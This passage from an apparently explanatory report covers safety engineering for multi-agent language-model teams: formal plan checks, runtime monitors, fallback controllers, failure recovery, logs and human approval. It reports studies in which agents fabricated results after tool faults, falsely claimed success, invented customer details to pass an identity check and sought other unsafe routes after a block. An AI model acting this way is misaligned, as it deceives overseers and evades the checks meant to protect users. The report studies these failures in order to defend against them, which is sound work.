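Expert review reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If a model translates each rule correctly 83% of the time and an expert catches 90% of the errors, 1.7% of the rules are still wrong. In a set of 20 rules, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 29% (1 − 0.983²⁰).

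Even without knowing temporal logic, the operator can find many of these errors by writing example plans for each rule, some that should pass and some that should fail. A plan in which ambulances leave during a flood alert would expose the faulty formula. *As You Wish* (2026) describes another precaution. In its system for agricultural robots, one language model writes the mission and a separate one writes the formal rule. At first, the two share no information, so the rule can't copy a mistake in the plan. However, two copies of the same model could still misread the operator's sentence in the same way.

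Missing rules are harder to find than wrong ones. The largest Penn State scenario had four rules about order and simultaneous use, and none about a person entering the cell or a robot dropping a part. The rules should come from the hazard analysis, and any hazard without a formal rule needs some other protection.

### Whether the software can see what happens

Lim and colleagues also assume that the controller can observe every event that matters to safety. A silent fault breaks this assumption. In the gear and pin example, the pin robot might report that it has finished while its arm is stuck above the board. The gear robot would then move in, as the approved plan allows, and the arms would collide even though the plan was checked correctly. The board therefore needs its own sensor, so that the controller does not rely only on the robot's report.

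Tang and colleagues make a similar assumption but state more precisely how the record may be wrong. It must underestimate battery levels, list every active equipment reservation, and never show temporary restrictions as looser than they are. They claim only that an accepted plan follows the rules in their model, and explicitly do not claim that it is physically safe.

The record can also change between the check and the start of work. Lim and colleagues' controller checks a plan for one product. If two products need the same robot, each plan could pass separately and still conflict with the other. The controller should approve plans one at a time, check each against those already approved, and reserve the equipment in the same step, so that a second plan can't pass while the robot still appears to be free.

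This kind of temporal logic also cannot express durations or distances, only the order of events. It can specify that the pin arrives before the gear, but not that an ambulance arrives within eight minutes or that two vehicles stay seven metres apart. Researchers use other notations for time limits and measured values, and these can make both translation and checking harder.

### What carries over to dispatch

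Formal checks of joint plans appear to be untested in emergency dispatch. The closest system in Dantas and colleagues' review is ResQConnect, a disaster-response platform with several agents. It relies on a fixed order of work, restricted message formats and practical tests, and does not formally state or prove a safety rule.

The method would face a problem in a dispatch centre, where some rules conflict and there may be no plan that keeps them all. Suppose one rule sends the nearest free ambulance to every cardiac arrest and another forbids leaving a district without an ambulance. When the district's last ambulance is also the nearest one to a cardiac arrest, every plan breaks a rule, and repairing the plan five times would only waste time.

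The service should therefore separate absolute rules from preferences. One absolute rule is that an ambulance can't take two emergency jobs at once. District cover can be a preference that affects how plans rank, much as Tang and colleagues' soft constraints do. The service can also use formal methods months in advance to search for situations where no plan satisfies every absolute rule. Medical and operational managers can then decide which rule to relax, instead of leaving the choice to an agent during an emergency.

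Checking a joint plan can also take too long. A check that averages 25 seconds for four robots would use almost half of the 60 seconds that a centre has to begin alerting responders, and any repair to the plan would take more time. Searching every joint state of 30 ambulances is not feasible.

A dispatch centre can use a much smaller check because it usually adds one assignment at a time. An ordinary program can confirm almost instantly that the ambulance has no other job, that the route uses no street marked as closed, and that the agent has authority over the crew. Like a human checkpoint, the check needs a time limit. If it finds a conflict or doesn't finish in time, a dispatcher should immediately see the call, the proposed ambulance and the reason for the delay, and be able to send help anyway.

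### What carries over to city plans

City planners have plenty of time to check a plan, but many of their aims are hard to write as formulas. A pleasant street or a fair balance between neighbourhoods has no neutral definition, unlike the capacity of an evacuation route or the distance to a school.

Formal rules suit the stages of a large project. In the riverside example, the town must not permit the last 400 homes before it has raised River Road. A planner might copy the form of the gear and pin rule:

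¬permit_400 U road_raised

But this formula also requires the town to raise the road eventually. A plan that neither raises the road nor permits the extra homes would fail the check, although nobody would be in danger. Testing the formula on such a plan would reveal the mistake. The town needs a weaker form of "until", which allows for neither event happening.

Most other checks on a city plan are calculations that need no formal proof, such as comparing the number of cars with the capacity of the roads that stay dry in a flood. Whatever the method, the result should list the aims the software did not check. If a council sees only the word "verified", it may assume that the check covered fairness and character as well as flooding.

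### Other ways to check a plan

Dividing the plan into parts is the most direct way to limit the growth in states. In compositional checking, software checks each part separately and describes its effect on the others in a contract, which specifies what must be true before the part starts and what will be true when it ends. *Soteria* (2026) uses such contracts for smaller plans inside a larger one, and rejects a plan before execution if it could break a rule or get stuck. If a factory has four robots with five stages each, dividing them into two separate cells reduces the number of joint states from 625 to 25 in each cell. The guarantee is as strong as before if every part meets its contract and the contracts cover everything the cells share. For example, two cells that use the same compressed-air line could interfere with each other if no contract covers the line.

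Model checking can also examine strategies, meaning what a group of agents could bring about whatever the others do. A city could check whether its dispatch and road-closure agents could together keep a street closed indefinitely, even if neither plans to. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a tool for such questions, tested on artificial benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario. Real agents rarely know one another's full state. Dantas and colleagues note that no algorithm can answer every such question about agents with this limited knowledge if they also remember everything they have observed. Strategy checks are therefore better suited to a simplified model of the agents' permissions, before the team goes into service, than to each new plan.

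A dry run carries out the plan in a simulator first. Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, tested something close to this with two simulated vehicles on a shared road network. Software turned each language model's plan into a predicted path and checked that the vehicles would stay at least seven metres apart. If the paths came too close, the software sent one model the place and time of the conflict, and that model replanned while the other vehicle kept its route. Avoiding collisions became harder as the number of destinations rose from two to nine. The researchers also flew a real drone, but never two at once, so they tested coordination only in simulation.

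A dry run can include distances, speeds and turning circles that temporal logic leaves out, but it follows only one version of events. In a simulation where placing the pin takes ten seconds and carrying the gear takes fifteen, the plan from the table looks safe, because the collision happens only if the pin takes longer. Engineers should repeat the dry run with each step delayed in turn, though even many runs can't rule out every dangerous combination.

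The easiest option is to ask another language model to review the plan. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a formal check on a simplified planning benchmark. GPT-5 was 99.59% accurate when it judged directly whether a plan was valid. When it instead translated the plan and its goal for a model checker, accuracy was 95.89%, excluding the 6.87% of plans for which the translation produced no verdict. Some translations also passed the check without fully matching the original plan.

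This result is a fair argument against formal checks in which a language model writes everything the checker examines. It is a weaker argument against the Penn State method, in which software builds the plan's automaton from a structured task list and an expert confirms the rules. An accuracy of 99.59% also means that the verdict is wrong for about four in every 1,000 plans, and nothing indicates which ones. *VerifyLLM* (2025) combines the approaches by giving a language model a temporal-logic version of a robot's plan to guide its review. The language model still makes the final judgement, so the method doesn't prove that the plan is correct.

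| Method | What it can guarantee | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search of all joint states | No order of events in the model breaks a written rule | Missing or mistranslated rules, false sensor reports |
| Compositional checking | The same, if every part honours its contract | Anything shared that no contract covers |
| Model checking of strategies | No group of agents in the model can force a forbidden result | Behaviour or knowledge that the model leaves out |
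| Dry run in a simulator | The plan works in the simulated runs | Delays and faults that nobody simulated |
| Review by a second model | Nothing | Errors that both models make |

These methods can be combined. A factory could first search the plan for violations of its written rules, then run it in a simulator with some steps delayed. A second model could look for dangers that the rules don't cover. This model should be able to object to a plan, but not to approve one that has failed another check.

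## Handling failures while the team is running

A joint plan that passed every check can still fail if a belt jams, a message arrives late or an agent stops responding. The software around the agents then has to detect the failure, keep it from spreading, maintain a reduced service and bring the agents back safely. Afterwards, investigators need records of what happened.

### Detecting silent faults

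Agents handle failures much better when the tool reports them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into the tools of six language models in 1,920 trials. When a tool returned an error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. In 26.8% of cases, they also reported problems that did not exist, so the 58.8% probably includes some lucky guesses. Telling the agents to check after every call did not close the gap.

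An agent that misses a tool fault may invent a result. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. These failures began when the agent first accepted the faulty data, before it had retried anything. The best time to check a tool's output is therefore before the agent reads it.

In a factory, the software should check each report against independent evidence. When a belt signals that it has moved a plate to the second station, a barcode reader there should register the plate within, say, five seconds. If it doesn't, the software should report the move to the agents as "unconfirmed" instead of "success".

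Such checks need a low rate of false alarms. Suppose a line makes 5,000 belt moves a day, two of which fail silently, and the reader misses 1% of the plates that do arrive. Staff would get about 50 false alarms and two real ones each day, and would soon ignore them all. A second reading half a second later would cut the false alarms to about one every two days if the misses were independent. But a dirty lens would spoil both readings, so the factory should also count each reader's misses.

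Software can detect some silent faults without a sensor. If an agent requests a list of free ambulances in the northern district and the list includes one from the south, the database has ignored part of the request. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes software that runs checks like this on every result. The software estimates a check's false-alarm rate as 1 ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of good results that have passed the check. After 98 good results, the estimate is 1%. If a sufficiently reliable check fails again after one repeat, the software withholds the suspect values and gives the agent the name of another tool that could redo the step.

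An agent's claim to have finished also needs to be checked. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that operate design software. They claimed success in 153 of 156 attempts, but only 64% of those claims were correct, and 22 attempts were silent failures. When the software required the agents to measure the finished part before claiming success, silent failures fell to five. The agents then claimed success in about 81% of attempts, and 96% of those claims were correct.

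### Detecting loops and lost agents

A limit on retries stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, and the limit can be low. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents whose actions were checked before being carried out. The checker was the same model with separate instructions, and it could reject an action up to three times in a row. More than 95% of the runs of rejections ended after a single rejection. Only 28 conversations reached the limit, and just one of them succeeded. The reason for the rejection was the same all three times, so a fourth attempt would probably have failed too.

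In the factory experiment, the coordinator sent a plate back and forth between two stations. A retry limit would have missed this loop because each move worked. Software can catch it by tracking progress on the order. For example, it could raise an alarm when a plate enters inspection for the third time with no new good block. Each order also needs an overall limit on time and spending, in case the agents get stuck in a loop that nobody anticipated.

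The specification must state what happens when the limit is reached. Sah and colleagues' software accepted the agent's last proposal so that the conversation could continue. This was reasonable in an experiment, but a factory should reject the action and hold the order, and a dispatch centre should pass the call to a person.

Software can detect that an agent has stopped if each agent regularly sends a short "alive" message, known as a heartbeat. If an agent sends one every two seconds and the software raises an alarm after three misses in a row, the centre learns of a failure within about six seconds. On a network that randomly loses 1% of messages, three consecutive losses would cause a false alarm about once every 23 days for each agent. An agent can be stuck while its heartbeat continues, so the heartbeat should also include the time of the agent's last completed task.

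### Acting on current information

Information can become outdated while an agent is deciding what to do. Suppose an agent reads that Ambulance 12 is free and proposes to send it, but someone updates the ambulance's record before the order takes effect. The order is still safe if the update only corrects the mileage, but not if it shows that the crew has taken another job.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to handle such changes. The agents did computer administration, such as restarting jobs and granting access rights. The researchers introduced a change after the agent had decided what to do but before it acted. Without a check at the moment of action, 45.5% of decisions led to an unsafe change. Each check in the table reduced this to zero for the conditions the researchers had specified, but the checks differed in how much safe work they blocked.

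| Check at the moment of action | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Decisions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| This record has not changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

A dispatch centre should use the most specific check, which would confirm that the crew is on duty, has no other job and can reach the patient. Its weakness is that people have to list all the relevant facts. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that were not on the list, the check missed all five.

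The software must also track for itself which version of a record the agent read, because some models copied the version number wrongly. Phi-4-mini did so in 43.7% of its proposals, and when the software relied on the model's number, 14.7% of decisions ended in an unsafe change. The models were small, and larger ones may copy more accurately, but ordinary software can record the number with almost no overhead.

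### Keeping an error from spreading

The first step in containing a failure is to limit each agent's permissions to what its job requires. An inspection agent needs the camera and the tool that passes or rejects a plate, but it doesn't need to move the belt. Each agent should have its own login, so that an operator can cut off one agent without disabling the others. People should set these permissions in advance. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a narrower permission for each request. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts, mostly because the model left out a limit on the amount or the resource. None led to a completed unsafe action, which is a good reason to keep drafting an action separate from carrying it out.

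The software should also offer agents only the actions that are valid at that moment. In the simulated hexagonal factory, for example, agents could not inspect a plate before it arrived.

Errors can also spread through information. In the factory where a forecasting agent misread a chart, the purchasing agent should not have received the number as a fact. The shared record can label every entry as "reported" or "confirmed", and let agents use reported values for planning but not for orders, dispatches or machine movements. Only a sensor, an ordinary program or a person should be able to confirm an entry. The record should also list the decisions that used each value. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, the software can find and suspend the purchase, staff transfers and truck bookings that depend on it.

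### What runtime monitors have achieved

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well monitors block unsafe actions and how much valid work they block by mistake. Nearly all used simulators or customer-service benchmarks.

*AgentSpec* (2025) lets people write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule stops a simulated household robot from pouring water onto anything that should stay dry. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead learns from 30 earlier runs of a task how often each situation leads to danger. When the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, it either stops the robot or warns the model that controls it.

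Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested small programs that check an airline agent's proposed changes against the booking database. They added these checks because 78% of the GPT-4o mini agent's failures were silent, meaning that the agent cancelled or changed bookings against company policy and the database accepted the changes without an error.

| Monitor | Unsafe actions | Valid work |
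|---|---|---|
| *AgentSpec*, rules written by people | Hazardous tasks carried out fell from as much as 79% in one category to 0% in all | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| *ProbGuard*, strict threshold, stops the robot | Unsafe runs fell from 40.6% to 2.6% | Tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 10.4% |
| *ProbGuard*, strict threshold, warns the model | Unsafe runs fell from 40.6% to 14.1% | Tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 47.7% |
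| Reddy and colleagues, cancellation rule | Blocked 161 forbidden changes | Blocked no valid changes |
| Reddy and colleagues, baggage rule | Blocked 2 forbidden changes | Blocked 40 valid changes |

These results show that simple monitors can stop hazards that someone has described precisely. They are weaker evidence about unexpected hazards, because people wrote the household rules from descriptions of the same risks in the test. Rules written by a language model were less effective, stopping 95.6% of the hazardous household tasks but only five of eight traffic violations in a driving simulator. One of these rules banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

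A buyer should ask how many false blocks each rule causes, because an average across all the rules can hide a rule that performs badly. Across the five airline rules that Reddy and colleagues audited, 63 of 320 blocks were wrong, and the baggage rule caused 40 of them. Stricter settings can also block more legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026), which checks the actions of software-development agents, blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting and 18 of 50 in its strictest.

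Blocking an unsafe action doesn't complete the task. In one of Sah and colleagues' tests, the monitor intercepted 94.1% of forbidden actions, yet the agents completed almost none of the tasks within the rules. They did as badly without the monitor, so it wasn't the cause. Many had invented customer details to get past an identity check. Dantas and colleagues note that agents sometimes look for another unsafe route after a block. An airline agent's overall success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with Reddy and colleagues' checks, but in one task the agent kept repeating the blocked action and failed all five attempts.

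A monitor can fail as well. If one of the airline checks crashed, the software let the agent's action through. This default avoids false blocks but is wrong for a robot, where a crashed check should stop the command.

### Handing control to a simpler program

Some systems can't simply block an action and wait, because a moving vehicle keeps moving. The Simplex arrangement gives them something safe to do instead. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

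- an advanced controller, which performs well but offers no guarantee of safety
- a simple safe controller that engineers have verified
- a runtime monitor that decides which of the two is in control

The agent team acts as the advanced controller. It can propose any movement, but the movement takes effect only while the monitor allows it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the advanced one. For a factory cart, it might only brake in a straight line, and a program that small is much easier to verify than an agent.

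The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent harm. Suppose an agent drives a cart at 2 metres per second towards a closed gate, and the cart brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The monitor checks the position every 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.1 seconds to calculate. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage. In the worst case, the cart crosses the switching point just after a check, so the total delay is 0.5 seconds. With 0.2 metres for sensor error, the switching distance is:

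speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) + sensor error
= 2 × 0.5 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) + 0.2 = 3.2 metres

If a language model did the monitoring and took 2.3 seconds per answer, as the agents did in the fastest factory runs, the worst-case delay would be 4.9 seconds, the time taken by two answers and the brakes. The switching distance would grow to 12 metres, so in a 10-metre aisle the safe controller would have to keep the brakes on all the time. A slow monitor therefore makes the system either unsafe or useless, even if all its judgements are correct.

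Earlier warning also tends to bring more false alarms. In one simulated left turn, *ProbGuard* predicted a collision 0.34 seconds ahead at its most lenient setting and 1.76 seconds ahead at its middle setting. The cart in the example needs 1.6 seconds (3.2 metres at 2 metres per second), so only the middle setting would warn early enough, but it also raised false alarms on 75% of safe driving runs, compared with none at the lenient setting. The test included few safe runs and used a car rather than a factory cart, but a supplier should still report warning times and false alarms for the same setting.

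A dispatch centre can calculate a switching point in the same way. If a call must lead to an alert within 60 seconds, a dispatcher needs 25 seconds to choose an ambulance, and the monitor checks the queue every 5 seconds, the call has to pass from the agents to the dispatcher after 30 seconds.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what the safety case for such a system must examine, including any sensors, power, processors and communication links that the parts share. If the agent and the monitor both use a position sensor that is off by two metres, the monitor will switch to the safe controller two metres too late. Engineers also have to know which states the safe controller can still recover from, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies as the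 main constraint on a safe switching rule. A cart needs more distance to stop when it carries a heavier load or the floor is wet, so the monitor must be set for the worst conditions the factory allows.

The safe controller should stay in charge for a while after the danger has passed. If control returned to the agents immediately, an agent could drive at the gate again, trigger the brakes and repeat the cycle. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum time under the safe controller so that the system can stabilise.

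### A ladder of reduced service

Most failures don't require the whole service to stop. The operator can define several levels of reduced service in advance and move down only as far as necessary. The levels below are a starting point for a specification.

| What has failed | Dispatch centre | Robot cell | Signal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agents propose ambulances | Agents choose each production step | Agents propose changes to adaptive timing |
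| The agents | A scheduling program proposes the nearest suitable ambulance | The cell runs the last approved program | Adaptive timing continues without the agents |
| The conventional planning software too | Dispatchers choose, using the call list and a map | The cell finishes the current part and accepts no new orders | Each junction follows its stored timing plan |
| The main computers or network | Staff use paper, telephone and radio | Local controllers carry out a controlled stop | Each junction keeps its stored plan, using its own clock |
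| The local equipment or building | Another centre takes the calls | Power to the motors stays off | Lights flash, and police direct traffic at busy junctions |

Only the robot cell can normally stop completely. The signal network can switch one junction to flashing lights, but switching every junction at rush hour would be dangerous and could block ambulances. The dispatch centre can never stop, so its last fallback has to be another centre with enough staff and access to the open calls.

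Each level must work without the equipment that has just failed. If the scheduling program runs on the same server as the agents, one crash disables both levels. Each level also needs enough capacity. Ten dispatchers who spend four minutes on each call can handle 2.5 calls a minute. At London's average of three a minute, the queue would grow by 30 calls an hour, so this level would be safe only as a temporary measure until more staff arrived.

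The CISA guidance recommends that operators update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover AI failures and ways to bypass or replace the AI. For each level of service, the procedures should specify what triggers it, who can order it and how long the service can stay at that level.

### Recovering from half-finished actions

After a failure, the agents may not know which actions took effect. An agent might order Ambulance 12 to a patient and get no reply. If the order was lost, the agent should repeat it, but if only the reply was lost, a repeated order could send a second ambulance. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested having the software check whether an action has already succeeded before retrying it. In dispatch, the software would look for a crew that has accepted the job. Giving each order a unique number also helps,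 because the receiving system can ignore a number it has already processed.

Physical actions are harder to repeat safely. "Insert a red block" adds a second block if the agent sends it twice, while "make sure slot three holds a red block" does not. Where possible, machine commands should describe the intended result. For each remaining command, the specification should state whether the team may repeat it, must undo it or must ask a person. If assembly stops halfway, the plate should go through inspection before the agents add anything to it.

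### Reconciling records after a network split

A network split leaves two parts of a system running but unable to communicate. During a flood, for example, the control room and a field command post might both see Ambulance 12 as free and assign it to different patients.

The simplest protection is deciding in advance who keeps authority over each vehicle during a network split. If the field post has authority over Ambulance 12, the control room can't assign it until the link returns or a person reaches the crew by radio. Shared servers can use a majority rule. If five servers split into groups of three and two, only the group of three may change assignments, though the smaller group can still record calls. Both rules leave some ambulances temporarily unavailable to one side, which is usually better than assigning one ambulance to two patients.

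When the link returns, the software should keep every call from both records until a dispatcher confirms which are duplicates. It must not resolve conflicts by keeping the newest entry, because the clocks may differ and a newer entry may be wrong. For ambulances, the crew's report of its position and job should take priority over either record. A person should resolve any remaining conflict, and the agents should not assign the affected ambulance until then.

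### Returning the agents to service

Restarting an agent can bring back the original fault if its record still wrongly lists an action as successful. The operator should rebuild the record from confirmed information or restore a copy from before the fault. CISA's guidance recommends keeping a known good state to restore from.

Before the agents regain control, the operator should confirm that:

- engineers have found the cause, or have removed the affected function
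- the record matches the real positions of vehicles, parts or people
- no half-finished or conflicting action remains
- the agents' proposals have been acceptable for a set period while the fallback was still in control
- the fallback is ready for another failure

The agents should take back one function or district at a time, preferably during a quiet period. If they fail again within a day, they should stay out of service until an engineer has investigated, even if they perform well after a restart.

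### Reconstructing a joint decision

Investigators of a joint decision have to find out what information each agent had when it acted. In the Mill Street case, where an ambulance drove into a closed street, the two agents' final messages would show only that one closed the street and the other chose a route. To find the cause, investigators also need the log entry showing that the dispatch agent used an outdated map from 14:00.

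| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What did each agent know? | The exact text and data it received, with the source, time and version |
| Why did it act then? | The message, event or instruction that led to the action |
| What did it do? | The full tool call, the tool's reply and any independent sensor reading |
| Which system made the choice? | The version of the model, its instructions, settings and tools |
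| Did a safeguard intervene? | Every check that passed, failed or did not run, and every change of controller |
| What did people do? | What the screen showed, and each approval, change or override |

Investigators need to know the order of events as well as their content. If the two agents' clocks differ by two minutes, the log could wrongly show the ambulance leaving before the street closed. Each message should have a number, and each action should list the messages the agent had already read. Investigators can then work out the order without relying on the clocks.

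The surrounding software should write the log, since an agent's own account may include an invented result. The software must also save the agents' outputs, because running the same model again may produce a different answer. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs. One way to make them is to store a digital fingerprint of the previous entry with each new one, so that an entry changed later no longer matches its fingerprint. A copy on a separate computer protects the log if the main system fails.

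Language models can help search a long log, but investigators should be careful about letting them interpret it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two models that classified the agents' behaviour agreed only moderately (kappa 0.58). Their agreement rose to 0.91 when they compared the agents' answers with the known truth. If a log includes independent sensor readings, investigators can similarly check the agents' reports against them.

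## Keeping people in command of the team's decisions

Most proposals for agent teams rely on a person to approve important decisions. Approval stops some bad decisions, but in recent experiments people approved many others, often while confident in their judgement. A specification should therefore treat the approver like any other safeguard, with limited capacity and an error rate that someone has to measure.

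### Drones that wait for confirmation

Two Danish research projects have built human approval into a working prototype, a team of five AI agents described in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026). NAMUR covers robots and drones for search and rescue and firefighting, and PERSIST covers drones that monitor sites such as power plants for days at a time.

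If an operator tells the team to search the eastern tree line, a coordinator agent interprets the instruction and divides the task. A spatial agent finds the tree line on a map that also shows the drones and the responders on the ground, and a swarm agent selects suitable drones. An events agent handles scheduled instructions, such as bringing every drone back at 18:00, and a summariser agent reports what happened. Fixed programs, not the language model, calculate distances and control the flight. Before any drone moves, the operator previews the swarm agent's request and must confirm it.

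The fixed programs prevent calculation errors but don't catch wrong instructions. If the spatial agent picks the wrong tree line, the program will correctly compute a flight to the wrong place, so the preview should show the destination on a map. The summaries also need checking because the coordinator uses them to interpret later commands. A buyer should ask when the operator confirms a scheduled flight, since conditions at 18:00 may differ from those at noon.

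Merritt and colleagues base their requirements on work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with security staff at a power plant:

- The design must make clear where a person authorises an action, and the record must show who did.
- Experts on site must be able to change the agents' limits quickly.
- Operators must be able to direct the whole group or take over a single drone.
- The screen must show uncertainty, and the defaults must be cautious.
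- Tests must measure the operators' awareness, trust and coordination effort as well as the success of the task.

The researchers have used the prototype to control real ground and aerial vehicles, which is evidence that the design can work. But their position paper gives no figures for how often operators confirmed a bad request, so it does not show that the design is safe.

### How many bad requests people approve

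*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026; not the group that tested AI judges) did measure this, by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the agent may send an auditor only summary totals, but it has copied the raw invoices into a file and asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the file's history.

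| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information, and the further gain from linking the facts could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about one unsafe request in four. They were untrained volunteers, so control room staff might do better. But the volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than control room staff would, and people who rarely see one may check less carefully.

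Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of these, while those who first set standing rules blocked only 40%, because they mostly chose "ask me" as the rule and then said yes. The rule-setting group approved by hand 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that it let through. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, so the exact gap is uncertain. Participants reported a strong sense of control whichever method they used.

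Confidence was just as misleading in a study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a fault. Eye tracking and heart rate did not reliably show who was missing faults, so a control room shouldn't count on such sensors to detect inattention.

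People were more careful after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. They found 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a failure, but only one of 11 when a task without faults came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one alarming incident will not keep a team of approvers alert for months.

Skilled programmers found more faults than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Anyone who approves the agents' decisions should therefore know the underlying job. For example, a trained dispatcher should approve ambulance assignments, not someone trained only to use the software.

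### When people ignore a correct alert

The best evidence from live emergency dispatch points to the opposite problem. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen of an older kind of AI that listened to calls and put an alert on the dispatcher's screen when it suspected a cardiac arrest. Among 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

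Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But 82% of its alerts were false, and according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, it gave no reasons for its predictions. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have found 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 2.7% more ambulances.

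People may stop checking an agent's proposals because they are nearly always right, or start ignoring its alerts when nearly all of them are false. Training alone probably won't solve either problem. A buyer should set a limit on false alerts and test how often the service's own staff accept bad proposals.

Alerts can also narrow a supervisor's attention. Merritt and colleagues warn that strong alerts may improve short-term performance but weaken the supervisor's overall view. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight web tasks themselves and supervised an agent on eight others. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the results, supervision helped people avoid manipulative web pages but narrowed their attention and added mental effort. A dispatcher studying one urgent request might not notice that the next district has run out of ambulances, so the overview should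 stay visible next to every alert.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, found that touch signals, with or without visual ones, raised awareness compared with visual signals alone, without adding to the workload. However, participants rated their own awareness, which is a weak measure given how confident people are when they miss faults.

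### How many machines one person can follow

Researchers often estimate the number of robots one person can control with a measure called fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026) explains that it depends on activity time, which is how long a robot can work after an instruction, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to give one. In its simplest form:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

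If a drone can search for five minutes after a 30-second instruction, one operator can handle ten drones. If the operator also needs 30 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, the number falls to five. It falls further if several drones need help at once.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that no single limit on swarm size fits every task. In their experiments, 34 people watched short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and reported the colour of the one that disappeared. Adding two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. After a small reduction in the number of drones, people still felt a higher workload than usual. A service should therefore avoid suddenly giving one operator a colleague's whole fleet.

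The largest example is a US military field exercise in which one commander completed missions with 100 air and ground robots, as reported in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023). The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, according to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. The commander chose prepared "plays" and adjusted them slightly rather than steering the robots, according to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*.

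A swarm like this also needs other staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), about a swarm for the same military programme, lists five human roles, including an operator, an engineer who looks after the robots' condition and support staff in the field. The exercise therefore shows that one person can direct 100 robots when software and colleagues handle the details, but not that one person can check 100 robots' decisions.

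There is less evidence for software agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) observed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once. Five kept two to four sessions visible side by side, and the small windows made details easy to miss. The study described these working habits but did not test how many sessions a developer could manage.

The law may let one person control fewer drones than the technology allows. *GURU* (2026) notes that under US civil rules, one person may not fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. An American fire service that wanted one operator for a whole fleet would first need that waiver.

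### How long it takes to regain control

None of these experiments measured how quickly a person can take over from a team of language-model agents. The closest figure comes from the Copenhagen trial, in which dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest on average about 20 seconds after the alert. They were already talking to the caller, so someone who took over an unfamiliar call would probably need longer.

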